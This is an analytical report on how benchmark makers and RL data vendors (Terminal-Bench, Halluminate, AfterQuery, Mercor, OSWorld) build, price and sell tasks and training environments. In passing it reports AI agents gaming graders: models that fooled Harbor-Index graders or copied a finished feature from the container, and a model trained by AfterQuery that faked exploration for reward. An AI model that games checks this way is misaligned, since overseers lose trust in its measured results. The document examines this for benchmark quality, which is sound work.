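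Training also needs graders that resist cheating, and Harbor's format helps a little. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that the format prevents a common mistake in the older one, in which task authors copied the tests into the container, where an agent might read them. It also allows partial scores, so a grader can reward an attempt that completes most of the task.

The format doesn't make good tasks any easier to write or check. Shaw found that people enjoy writing tasks and dread reviewing them, and says that writing the grader is often the hardest part. The format also puts the benchmark's integrity at risk, because the published Terminal-Bench tasks are already in it and a laboratory could train on them as easily as it could run the test.

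Shaw openly wants people to use tasks for training, though not these ones. In the cycle Shaw describes, a company turns its employees' work into tasks, trains an agent on them, deploys it, and makes new tasks from the records of what the agent did. Shaw expects demand for such tasks to "explode".

### What data vendors contribute

Data vendors have helped build Terminal-Bench since at least version 2.0. Snorkel AI contributed tasks to that version, and its staff helped analyse the results. Merrill and Shaw said in their release announcement that several laboratories and data vendors had called the tasks some of the best environments they had seen. This is unusual praise for a benchmark, because the laboratories and vendors were judging the tasks by the standards of the training market.

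By version 3.0, the sponsors included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models the benchmark ranks, and the vendors Scale AI, Snorkel AI, Turing and Handshake AI. For version 4.0, the team thanked Scale AI, Snorkel AI, Turing and Bespoke Labs, among others, for reporting or repairing faulty tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI helped pay for the leaderboard runs.

Some of the vendors' work is tedious but valuable. One Snorkel AI employee ran the reference solutions and graders many times, in parallel and back to back, to find failures that a single clean run would miss, and reported faults that the checks before launch had missed. The vendors presumably learn from the work too, since they see where the best models fail and what the maintainers will accept, and can use this knowledge in the tasks they sell. But the review is public, so competitors can learn much of the same.

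Neither Merrill nor Shaw appears to have founded a company. In March 2026 Shaw was still on the staff at Laude. The July announcement of version 3.0 lists "Harbor and Laude Institute" as hosts, which suggests that Harbor is separate from the institute, but neither that announcement nor the one for version 4.0 mentions investors or a paid product. The start-up in Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents* also came out of Stanford, but it sells insurance and is unrelated. A company could still follow. Konwinski and fellow students at Berkeley built Spark, a free data-processing program, and then co-founded Databricks to offer the best place to run it.

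### Telling hard tasks from broken ones

Having 54 benchmarks in one format let the team search all of them for the hardest tasks. But a task that no model solves may be impossible. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* (2026) describes how the team started with 6,627 tasks and separated the hard ones from the impossible ones.

1. Three models, each in two harnesses, made three attempts per task. The team kept a task if at most six of the 18 attempts succeeded, which left 1,311.
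2. Gemini 3 Flash examined each remaining task along with its tests, reference solution and all 18 attempts. It looked for tests that check something the instruction never mentions, requirements that no test covers, and difficulty that comes from trivial details such as an unstated file format. This left 307.
3. Fourteen reviewers with experience in the relevant fields applied the same criteria, and three senior reviewers picked 100 tasks, making sure that no single field or benchmark dominated.
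4. For each new attempt at these tasks, a judging model decided whether the grader had been right. Reviewers repaired the faulty tasks, ran the models again and repeated the process. They dropped 18 tasks, which left 82 from 29 benchmarks.

About a third of the hardest candidates were broken. In one task from SWE-bench Pro, the tests required labels and log messages that the instruction didn't specify. Other faults made tasks too easy. In tasks from FeatureBench, the agent was supposed to build a new software feature, but its container already held a finished copy, and stronger models copied it.

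The automated check seems fairly reliable. When the team repeated it on 74 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 instead of Gemini, the two models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, and Gemini never accepted a task that Opus rejected. Two models can still miss the same flaws, which is a reason to keep human reviewers.

GPT-5.5 did best on the finished set, solving 21 of the 82 tasks (25.6%). The judging model reviewed 1,414 attempts and found nine that had fooled the grader and 39 that had failed because of a fault in the grader or the equipment. Some scores are low partly because of how the tasks were chosen. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was one of the three models whose failures determined which tasks to keep.

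The first step alone cost more than $300,000 in computing, which few academic groups could afford. A data vendor could use the same procedure to prepare training tasks, except that it would have to discard tasks that a model never solves, which a benchmark can keep.

### A benchmark with scientists in charge

The team was stricter about who should write the tasks when it extended the benchmark to scientific research. It states on the front page of Terminal-Bench-Science that "Scientists, not model developers or data vendors, set the bar". Practising researchers propose tasks from their own work, such as reconstructing an image or calibrating a sensor. One group of reviewers checks the science, another checks the grader, and a final reviewer decides whether the task is good enough. Of 920 proposals, 464 were approved, 386 became finished submissions, and 70 were included in the first release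 in August 2026.

This arrangement keeps vendors from deciding what counts as good scientific work, but it leaves the benchmark connected to training, as the team intends. The team's stated aim is a feedback loop in which scientists supply problems and laboratories improve their models until the models can solve them. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0% of the tasks. By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1%.

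## Halluminate, AfterQuery and others: publishing a benchmark and selling the training data

Terminal-Bench's creators let data vendors contribute to the benchmark but control it themselves. Halluminate and AfterQuery, two young companies in San Francisco, both write benchmarks and sell training material. AfterQuery started with finance, and Halluminate later specialised in it. Financial work is valuable, and few people outside the field can judge whether a model has done it properly.

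### Halluminate: from live websites to simulated deals

Jerry Wu and Wyatt Marshall, who met as computer science students at Cornell, founded Halluminate in 2024. They first built tests for companies that make browser agents, which are models that use websites on a person's behalf. Halluminate and the browser-agent company Skyvern released a public benchmark in May 2025, according to Steel.dev's *WebBench*. Skyvern's *Web Bench* describes 5,750 tasks on 452 live websites, with 2,454 of the tasks open to anyone.

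Live websites are poorly suited to training agents, because an agent learning to book flights by trial and error would have to buy tickets, and the site's owner can redesign the page or block the agent. Halluminate says it built Westworld, a set of imitation websites, because of the limits of Web Bench. In *Launch HN*, Wu, posting as wujerry2000 (2025), explained that the agent on the flight-booking site receives a request for a flight, and a program checks whether the final booking matches it. AI Engineer's *Halluminate*, a conference's profile of the company, lists testing and training as uses of Westworld, and Halluminate has published a set of Westworld tasks as a benchmark.

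Wu reported that one customer's agent became about 20% better at picking dates after training on the flight site. Wu didn't give the starting score, so the improvement could be 20 percentage points or much less. The result also covers only one small skill, which the agent practised on the kind of page where agents use it.

In August 2026 Halluminate released Westworld Finance Diligence Bench, which covers due diligence, the examination of a company before someone buys it. Finance professionals wrote and reviewed its 88 tasks, using anonymised records of real private-equity deals. An attempt at a task can take hundreds of steps in a simulated desktop. Halluminate ran each model in both the model developer's command-line harness and Halluminate's own harness.

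In one task, the agent has to mark up a contract called a statement of work. It works from 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and notes from four meetings. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions and leave the settled clauses alone. Shao reports that the best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the benchmark. The agents left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that a later message had replaced.

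Halluminate's business is to turn such failures into training environments. To teach an agent not to rely on outdated information, for instance, it could simulate many deals, change a term partway through each one, and reward the agent only if the final contract has the newest version of that term. Shao describes this step as the point of the benchmark, but gives no example of an environment that came from one of the 88 tasks, and no measurement of how much training in such an environment improved a model. The venture firm Oak HC/FT nonetheless led a $30 million round in October 2026, bringing Halluminate's total funding to $38.5 million.

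Wu told Shao that four of the top five American laboratories with closed models are paying customers. Wu also said that the company is profitable, with annualised revenue in the middle of the eight-figure range, or very roughly $50 million. The figure is projected from one quarter's revenue for work that customers had received and paid for. That is a sounder basis than signed contracts, but the figure still comes from the company. It would be more than $5 million for each of the nine employees, although outside professionals write many of the tasks.

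### Environments that wear out

Halluminate can't sell the same environment for long. Wu estimates that the company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models. He calls this the "Moore's law of environments", after the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Complexity can mean longer attempts, harder reasoning or more files.

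Complexity that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 8 in two years. If it doubles every six months, the factors are 4 and 16. If complexity meant only the number of files, the 160-file contract task would need between 1,280 and 2,560 files by August 2028.

The estimate has a sensible basis, since a model stops learning from tasks that it always passes. But unlike a transistor count, Wu's "complexity" mixes several things and has no unit, so nobody outside the company can check the rate. More files don't necessarily make a task harder either, since an agent with a good search tool may find the latest email among 2,000 as easily as among 20. Wu also has a reason to believe that tasks soon stop being useful, because customers must then keep buying new ones.

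### AfterQuery: a finance test, then data for other people's tests

AfterQuery's founders, Spencer Mateega and Carlos Georgescu, were still at university when they started the company in February 2025. According to 智东西's *两个00后给英伟达供数据，估值215亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Forbes report, they tried to build a finance agent before turning to selling data.

AfterQuery's first benchmark paper, *FinanceQA*, came out in January 2025, a month before the company officially began. The benchmark tests basic analysis, financial concepts, and questions that an analyst can answer only by making assumptions about missing information. Only exact matches count as correct. AfterQuery reported that the leading models of the time failed about half of the tasks. *FinanceQA* concludes that progress would require training that emphasises financial rigour, accounting principles and reasoning from incomplete information.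 AfterQuery went on to sell data for this kind of training.

AfterQuery grew quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AI training data startup AfterQuery nabs $30M investment* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company had a $300 million valuation and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. By September, two unnamed people had told Forbes that the valuation had reached $3.2 billion, and one of them said the company was profitable. AfterQuery declined to comment. The company had agreed to the $300 million valuation some time before announcing it, so the rise took longer than five months.

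AfterQuery's *Human expertise, reimagined* tells readers that the company has "powered every lab to hillclimb core capabilities and benchmarks". Many of these benchmarks belong to other people. The company has published what happened when it trained small open models for two of them:

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | gpt-oss-20b | 3.1% | 17.0% |
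| τ²-bench, shop customers | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| τ²-bench, telephone customers | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| τ²-bench, airline customers | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 45.5% |

AfterQuery's *How We Improved Terminal-Bench 2.0 Scores by Over 5x* describes the first experiment. The researchers first trained the model to imitate successful attempts at terminal tasks from outside the benchmark, which raised its score from 3.1% to 13.5%. Reinforcement learning on further tasks then raised it to 17%. For this, they chose tasks that the model already solved between 10% and 80% of the time, and let it make 16 attempts at each. Even at a 10% success rate, there is about an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. They also gave partial credit, so an attempt that passed seven of a task's ten tests earned more credit than one that passed three.

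The researchers wanted the model to look around the computer before writing code, so they rewarded it for gathering information in its first turn. The model learned to make first moves that looked like exploration, then ignored what it had found. When the researchers rewarded only results instead, the model began to explore properly.

AfterQuery credits most of the gain to the quality of its data, but the experiment can't show that because the researchers didn't train a second copy of the model on someone else's data. Free collections of successful attempts might have worked as well, and large gains are easier for a model that starts at 3.1%. A laboratory deciding whether to buy would want to see AfterQuery's tasks compared with the cheapest alternative, on a model as strong as its own.

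In τ²-bench, the model serves simulated customers. AfterQuery trained the model on 1,057 successful conversations, again with no overlap. The untrained model invented order numbers, email addresses or other details in 91% of tasks and the trained model in 5%, which is probably a useful change.

The scores are less reliable, because AfterQuery tested the model at several points during training and reported the best score in each area. This lets luck inflate the result, as private testing does on Arena. The shop test has 40 tasks, so the model went from solving three to 13. With telephone customers it went from two to seven, though that score peaked early in training and then fell. The gain of ten tasks on the shop test is too large to put down to luck, but luck might explain a good part of the gain of five with telephone customers.

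The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also trains its own models, has used AfterQuery's data on a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA (2026) describes a training stage for this model that concentrates on agent work. In a passage of the report that AfterQuery quotes, NVIDIA says it selected AfterQuery tasks that "share important latent structure with GDPval", OpenAI's benchmark of professional office tasks. The similarities include working from files and producing a professional document.

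In *How we achieved a net win-loss margin of +21.4% on GDPval*, AfterQuery then trained a smaller NVIDIA model on the same dataset. The small model attempted the tasks, and training moved its choice of words towards that of a larger teacher model. The small model's average GDPval score rose by 5.1 points after 50 steps. AfterQuery supplied the tasks, but the larger model guided the training, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the data.

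### More companies with a benchmark

Andrew Ho, a co-author of the science benchmark GeneBench-Pro, left OpenAI in July 2026 to found a company that produces reinforcement learning datasets for science. The founders of Mechanize had made a similar move from an evaluation institute. Ho has worked for a potential customer, and so presumably knows what such a buyer checks before trusting a dataset. The benchmark may not have led to the company, since someone who can write hard scientific tasks might have done both anyway.

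Most larger vendors did the opposite and added benchmarks to an existing business. Mercor and Surge AI, which recruit experts to produce data, both publish them. So does Turing, which started as a marketplace for hiring programmers. Its *Benchmark agents on enterprise finance* presents a test built from company filings, spreadsheets and deal documents. *AfterQuery*, by the research firm Sacra, describes the general method, which is to find something that models do badly, build or adopt a benchmark that exposes it, and then make the data to fix it. Sacra's *AfterQuery Uses Public Research* calls such benchmarks a "storefront". They let a laboratory's engineers see the problem and judge the vendor's competence before anyone discusses a contract.

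Bespoke Labs, one of the vendors that helped the Terminal-Bench team with faulty tasks, builds imitation companies for agents to work in, with code, support tickets, email and chat. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the investors in Bespoke Labs. Employees of all three have also invested in Halluminate and AfterQuery.

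Some companies with well-known benchmarks may sell no training data. Andon Labs made Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Synaptic's *Tip-Offs*, a newsletter for investors, lists the company among RL environment start-ups but mentions only its work on benchmarks and evaluations. Vals AI, best known for independent testing, publishes a finance test described in its *Finance Agent*.

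| Firm | Benchmark | Which came first | What the firm sells | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor | APEX, APEX-Agents, APEX-SWE | The data business | Datasets, environments, tests | Sacra |
| Surge AI | AdvancedIF, Hemingway-bench | The data business | Expert-made data | Sacra |
| Turing | FinanceBench | The hiring business | Datasets, environments | Turing and Sacra |
| Bespoke Labs | Helped with faulty Terminal-Bench tasks | Unclear | Simulated companies for training and testing | Dina |
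| Andon Labs | Vending-Bench | Testing | Tests; no known sale of training data | Synaptic |
| Vals AI | Finance Agent | Testing | No known sale of training data | Vals AI |

Nobody has compiled a complete list of these companies, and a partial list like this one favours the successful ones. Start-ups get into the news when they raise money, but there is little record of benchmarks that nobody used or data companies that closed after six months. Synaptic's list is explicitly biased in this way, since it ranks companies by growth in website visits. Halluminate comes first, with 429% growth in three months.

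So the cases can show how a benchmark helps to sell data, but not how often it does. Many founders also come from other backgrounds. Synaptic's short biographies of five founders of environment companies mention jobs at Uber, Prime Intellect and a start-up that Salesforce bought. None of the biographies mentions an earlier benchmark, although one of the five founders, Mateega, had published *FinanceQA*.

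### Cai's complaint

Sean Cai, who studies the data market and tests models privately, attacked the combination of benchmark and sales pitch in a talk to AI engineers. Cai (2026), in *State of Data*, describes a vendor that works like this:

1. It hires experts, who use a chatbot to come up with plausible tasks.
2. The experts solve the tasks.
3. The vendor keeps the tasks on which a model's answer differs from the expert's.
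4. It publishes those as a difficult benchmark.
5. It sells data that will raise a model's score on the benchmark.

Cai compares this to climbing imaginary mountains. The tasks may be hard because of how the vendor picked them, not because the profession is hard in that way. An expert who invents an exercise may also leave out whatever makes the real job difficult, such as a client who changes the terms in the ninth email. A laboratory could then buy data that raises its model's score without making the model better at the job. Cai also alleges that vendors routinely pass off invented exercises as records of real work.

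The vendors answer that their customers need someone to find real failures. AfterQuery says it starts by asking where and why models fail in professional settings. Wu says tasks are valuable only if they reflect work that people want done, which takes a lot of feedback from experts. They have a point, because a vendor that ignored a model's weaknesses would produce tasks too easy to be useful for training.

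Cai does much the same. In a private finance test, Cai found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within three points of each other, but GPT-5.5 was better at arithmetic and Opus 4.8 at choosing the method. The findings appear in a report on RL environments for laboratories, since they suggest what data each model needs next. Cai also has a commercial interest in helping established businesses make money from records of their own work, the kind of data Cai considers more realistic.

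Both sides therefore agree that failures are worth finding, but they disagree about whether the failures in a vendor's benchmark come from the job or from the exercise the vendor designed. Buyers can't tell from the score, so they have to look at where the tasks came from. Halluminate has a fairly good answer, because its tasks draw on real deals, though professionals still turned those deals into problems. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), the paper behind Vals AI's test, describes a process that started even further from the models. Finance professionals first listed the common tasks in their work, then wrote 537 questions across nine categories, and a different expert checked each one. A benchmark made this way can turn out to be easy for models, which is a risk for a company that wants to show customers where models fail.

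### What happens when a vendor keeps the failures

The third step in Cai's list has a statistical effect even if every task is realistic. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 tasks, and model A solves each half the time, more or less at random. The vendor runs A once on each task and keeps the roughly 500 that A failed.

A scored 0% on those 500 tasks because the set includes only tasks it failed. If the vendor runs A again, unchanged, it will solve about 250 of them, or 50%, because its bad luck on the first run won't carry over. If the vendor trained A on useless data between the two runs, the data would seem to have raised the score from 0% to 50%.

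The vendor can easily fix this by discarding the results of the selection run and testing the untrained model again before measuring any improvement. AfterQuery's Terminal-Bench experiment doesn't have this problem, because other people had chosen the 89 tasks and AfterQuery averaged five fresh runs.

A comparison between models is harder to correct. Suppose model B is as good as A and also solves half of the 1,000 tasks. If the vendor publishes A's results from the run used to choose the tasks, A scores 0% on the chosen tasks and B scores about 50%. Running A again closes the gap in this example, but only because every task was equally hard for A.

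Real models have strengths and weaknesses. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 tasks, A solves half of the tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. B has the same success rates, but its strong tasks are split evenly between A's strong and weak halves. Each model averages 50% on the full set. If the vendor runs A once and keeps the tasks it fails, about 100 come from A's strong half and 400 from its weak half. On a second run, A solves about 80 tasks from each group, or 32% of the 500, while B still solves about 50%.

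| How A's ability varies | A in the selection run | A when run again | B, equally good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task is a coin toss | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong on half, weak on half | 0% | 32% | 50% |
| The same, keeping only tasks A failed four times | 0% | 20% | 50% |

The last row shows that more careful screening doesn't help A. Requiring four failures in a row removes nearly all the tasks that A failed by bad luck, leaving almost entirely tasks from its weak half. A's score of 20% then accurately measures how it does on those tasks, but the 30-point gap makes it look far worse than a model that is equally good overall. The gap would disappear if both models were weak on the same tasks, but Cai's finance results suggest that leading models often aren't.

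A vendor can shrink the gap by screening with several models, as the Harbor-Index team did, or avoid it by choosing tasks without looking at any model's answers. Readers need to know which method the vendor used, because a top score of 51%, like the one on Halluminate's benchmark, could come from ordinary deal work that the best model gets half right, or from what was left of a much easier collection after the vendor removed every task that some other model could do.

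## What laboratories buy, and how benchmarks steer the choice

A laboratory that likes a vendor's benchmark can buy tasks or the simulated software in which a model attempts them, or both. Laboratories and vendors usually keep their terms private, so most public figures come from interviews. Barber and Denain collected their figures around the start of 2026.

### Prices and contracts

| Purchase | Reported price |
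| --- | --- |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex application such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract for a quarter | Often six or seven figures |

Website copies are the simplest product. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes companies that hire overseas developers to imitate sites such as the food-delivery service DoorDash. OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf. Even 500 copies would have cost only about $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse the copies for later models.

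A copy of Slack, the workplace chat program, costs more because it has to behave like the original in many more situations. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that sellers often use AI to produce buggy websites that are useless for training.

Another researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At the usual prices, $400,000 would buy between 200 and 2,000 tasks. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks that it generated automatically. Buying that many would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Laboratories therefore have little reason to buy tasks they can produce in bulk themselves.

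Two founders independently said that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A vendor therefore earns more from an exclusive sale unless it can find more than four or five buyers, and few can. Kourabi and Patel put the number of environment companies at more than 35 in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen of these companies and wants many competing sellers so that prices fall. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying the vendors' margins. At Google, individual research teams decide what to buy. Google also owns programs such as Sheets and Docs, which other laboratories have to copy.

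Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 news report that Barber and Denain cite. The amount it went on to spend isn't public. For comparison, Barber and Denain give a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, and $1 billion is about 5% of that. It would be a larger share of Anthropic's own computing budget, since Anthropic is smaller, but computing would still cost far more than environments.

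If Anthropic spent the whole billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it would get 500,000 of them. Training on them would cost another $1.2 billion, using Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing power per task. At $200 each, the same billion would buy five million tasks, which would need $12 billion of computing power. A laboratory that bought only cheap tasks would soon run out of computing power to train on them.

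### The market by late 2026

Sales have grown quickly since those interviews. Fleet sells copies of business applications such as Salesforce, which companies use to keep track of customers. According to The Information, Fleet's annualised revenue rose from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year, and it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of around $750 million. Halluminate's founder reports revenue of a similar size. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, a newer company that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, has raised $19 million in total. The training-data firm micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments.

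Mercor, which recruits experts to produce data, is much larger. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reports that its annualised revenue was $2 billion in June 2026. That figure covers all of Mercor's business, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the market for environments.

In July Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, for an undisclosed price. Deeptune had raised $43 million only months earlier, partly from Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, who told Lazarus that the possibility of buying the company later was a main reason he invested. The deal has since closed. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its previous one.

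Large vendors also know a lot about their customers' plans. In March 2026 hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. Lazarus reports that it included records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta sets up reinforcement learning. Foody says that every leading laboratory has since bought more from Mercor. But Kourabi and Patel explain that after Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several other laboratories largely stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to learn what data they needed most. Confidentiality is also one reason laboratories build environments themselves.

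### Why benchmark experience sells

A buyer can't easily judge a batch of tasks before using it. A weak grader may look fine until a model learns to exploit it, and by then the laboratory has paid for the training run. A widely used benchmark gives the buyer a sample of its makers' work that other people have already tried to find flaws in. It also shows whether the makers can set tasks at the right difficulty and know which parts of a job models get wrong.

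In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, Foody (2026) says that Mercor's experts were already doing much of the work of building environments when they wrote benchmarks. Deeptune supplied the software.

Graders take especially long to get right. The makers of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, spent more than 400 hours checking it before its release in April 2024. Users then reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says that repairing them took about ten people two months, and that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the makers found that the grader should accept answers whether or not the blank line between the paragraphs was also double-spaced. A stricter grader would penalize some correct answers during training.

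The makers of a benchmark with 100 good tasks may not be able to deliver 5,000. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control at scale as the main bottleneck. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them and make sure they aren't getting a chatbot to write the tasks. One founder said the main thing established data companies offer is that "they have the guys". Benchmark experience is therefore probably more useful for winning a first contract than for filling a large one.

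Mercor's purchases fit this pattern. Besides Deeptune, it bought Sepal AI, which made training data, benchmarks and environments (Orrick, *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026). Both companies had specialist skills, and Mercor has a network of more than five million experts.

### Whether these companies can last

There is a good argument that most companies of this kind will be short-lived. Once models have learned a skill, they can produce endless examples of it themselves, so the tasks that taught it become almost worthless. Similarly, models took over much of the work of the low-paid workers who wrote and ranked simple chatbot answers, and laboratories began to hire engineers and people with doctorates instead. A company that copies websites has to keep finding software that nobody has copied and that models can't already use. Coding agents also make copying easier, which attracts competitors,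 and some environments are available for free in open collections.

Foody takes the opposite view in the November announcement, that better models increase demand for specialised knowledge. Foody points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work that nobody has yet tested models on. Every company also has its own systems, policies and standards. Wu of Halluminate accepts that environments wear out quickly, but expects customers to keep paying for more complex ones.

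These replies support the case for the industry more than for any particular company in it. Demand could grow for years while individual vendors come and go. Deeptune, for example, lasted about two years before a larger firm bought it. The software also stays useful longer than the tasks, because a laboratory can write harder tasks for the copy of Salesforce it already owns. The copy is therefore a good purchase, but the laboratory has no reason to buy another.

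Besides supplying laboratories, Mercor now offers tests and training data to ordinary companies that want to adapt an open model to their own work. Foody says the usual order is to build public tests, then train a model to cut costs, then train models for customers.

### What model announcements reveal

If benchmarks steer what laboratories train for, the benchmarks that they advertise are a natural place to look for evidence. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, went through the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks:

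- Only one developer used 146 of them (63.2%), and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release.
- The most frequently highlighted, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The fifteenth appeared in 16.0%.
- The developers had fully or partly made 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. Just over half of those 36 came out in 2025.

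The developers didn't agree on what the tests measured either. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, while others put it under headings such as reasoning. Known faults also seem to have had little effect on a test's popularity. In July 2025 reviewers estimated that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of the chemistry and biology questions they examined in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the test's mentions that year came after the review.

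This is good evidence about what laboratories publicize but much weaker evidence about how they train, because Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements and had no access to training data or laboratories' private tests. A laboratory could train with 50 benchmarks in mind and advertise the five on which it did best, or train without considering any of them and then search for flattering results. Either approach would produce a long list of tests that few developers share.

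The study is evidence against the idea that one standard set of benchmarks directs the whole industry. Any shared pressure would have to come from the few benchmarks that many developers use. SWE-bench Verified was one of these, ranking fourth among benchmarks used for models whose weights aren't public. As the year went on, announcements featured more tests of agents and fewer of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Vendors were moving into office work at the time, so the tests and the purchases changed in the same direction, but the study can't show which changed first.

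### OSWorld and the trade in copied applications

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, built OSWorld to test whether a model can use a desktop computer, and has since examined how models came to do well on it. A model gets an instruction and a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The model controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short pieces of Python code. One typical task is to colour the background of an image green without changing the object in front. This takes about six actions in GIMP, a free image editor. The grader checks only the final state of the machine.

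XLANG Lab looked at UI-TARS and OpenCUA, the most successful models whose makers had published technical details, and concluded that they succeeded mainly because they learned from large collections of records showing what people saw and did while performing tasks on computers. XLANG Lab thought the public collections were still too small and suggested that gathering more of this data might make a viable business.

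This would give a laboratory that wanted a higher score a good reason to buy recordings. But the finding covers only two models, and it is a judgement about their published methods, not the result of a controlled comparison. At the time, UI-TARS scored higher at 40.0%, as did Claude 4 Sonnet at 43.9% and CoACT-1 at 60.76%. CoACT-1 was among the systems that added elaborate harnesses to reasoning models, some of which had no special training in computer use. So better general reasoning, as well as recorded actions, could raise the score.

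XLANG Lab also advised developers building training environments to cover a few programs thoroughly. For example, they could write reliable checks for a spreadsheet program and then add many business tasks that use those checks. Some people who worked on such benchmarks went into business, including WindowsAgentArena's lead authors, who built a similar test for Windows and founded a company called C/ua.

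A model can raise its OSWorld score without getting better at clicking through programs. In a review of the benchmark, Epoch AI found that about 15% of the 361 tasks need only typed commands. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the clicking with a Python script, for example to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the model is supposed to zoom out a little, but the grader would also accept zooming out until the text is too small to read. XLANG Lab had changed about 10% of the instructions since its big repair in July 2025, so results from different months may not be comparable.

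OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT Agent explain better than OSWorld does why laboratories bought vendors' copies of DoorDash, Salesforce and Slack. Paying customers use these products, but OSWorld didn't include them. Laboratories that mainly wanted to do well on OSWorld would have wanted practice in the programs it uses, such as GIMP and the office package LibreOffice, which they could install for free instead of buying a vendor's copy. OSWorld may still have encouraged laboratories to train models to use computers.

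The next version of the benchmark was much closer to what vendors were selling. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes longer tasks that involve email, banking, team chat and other online services, carried out on 31 websites that the researchers built and host.

| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released | April 2024 | June 2026 |
| Tasks | 361 | 108 |
| Median time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
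| Typical number of agent steps | About 30 | More than 300 |
| Best score in June 2026 | 83.5% | 20.6% |

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's rules, find the right amounts on a pile of receipts, compare them with bank charges, and look up the employee's details in an old report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user before submitting. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence but got details of the daily allowance and the attachments wrong.

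Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June test, earned 54.8% with partial credit, so strict scoring accounts for part of the drop from 83.5%. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that the high scores on the old version overstated progress. That seems fair if people took those scores to mean that models could do office work. Stronger models have come out since June.

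The researchers checked each task much as a careful vendor would. A coding agent wrote tests for the grader, two people completed the task independently, and several models attempted it while the team looked for ways to cheat. In one of their examples, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a grader that checks only the stops along the way would also accept a driving route. The origin of the tasks is a weaker point, because about 90% came from trained annotators, who often learned the software from tutorials and its documentation. Only a few came from interviews with people who do the job.

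The team also released the tasks and websites for anyone to use. At $20,000 each, 31 website copies would cost a laboratory $620,000. A laboratory could use the released tasks and websites for training as well as testing, so this benchmark competes with some of the companies that sell copied applications.

### Benchmarks or customers

Vendors were already selling copies of Slack, Salesforce and Gmail by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. The benchmark OSWorld 2.0 appeared five months later. This order suggests that, in this case, the vendors and the researchers were both responding to what businesses want agents to do.

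Vendors give much the same explanation. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories care about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Office work appeals to laboratories because businesses will pay for it and a program can often check the result. OpenAI designed GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, around economic value too. According to Kourabi and Patel, it includes more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations in large sectors of the economy.

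Customer demand doesn't fully explain what laboratories buy. Few customers need a model that can win a mathematics competition, yet AIME 2025 was the most advertised benchmark of its year. Mathematics became popular for training because the answers are easy to check. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for it might be shrinking, and a founder told them training on it carries over less well to other abilities.

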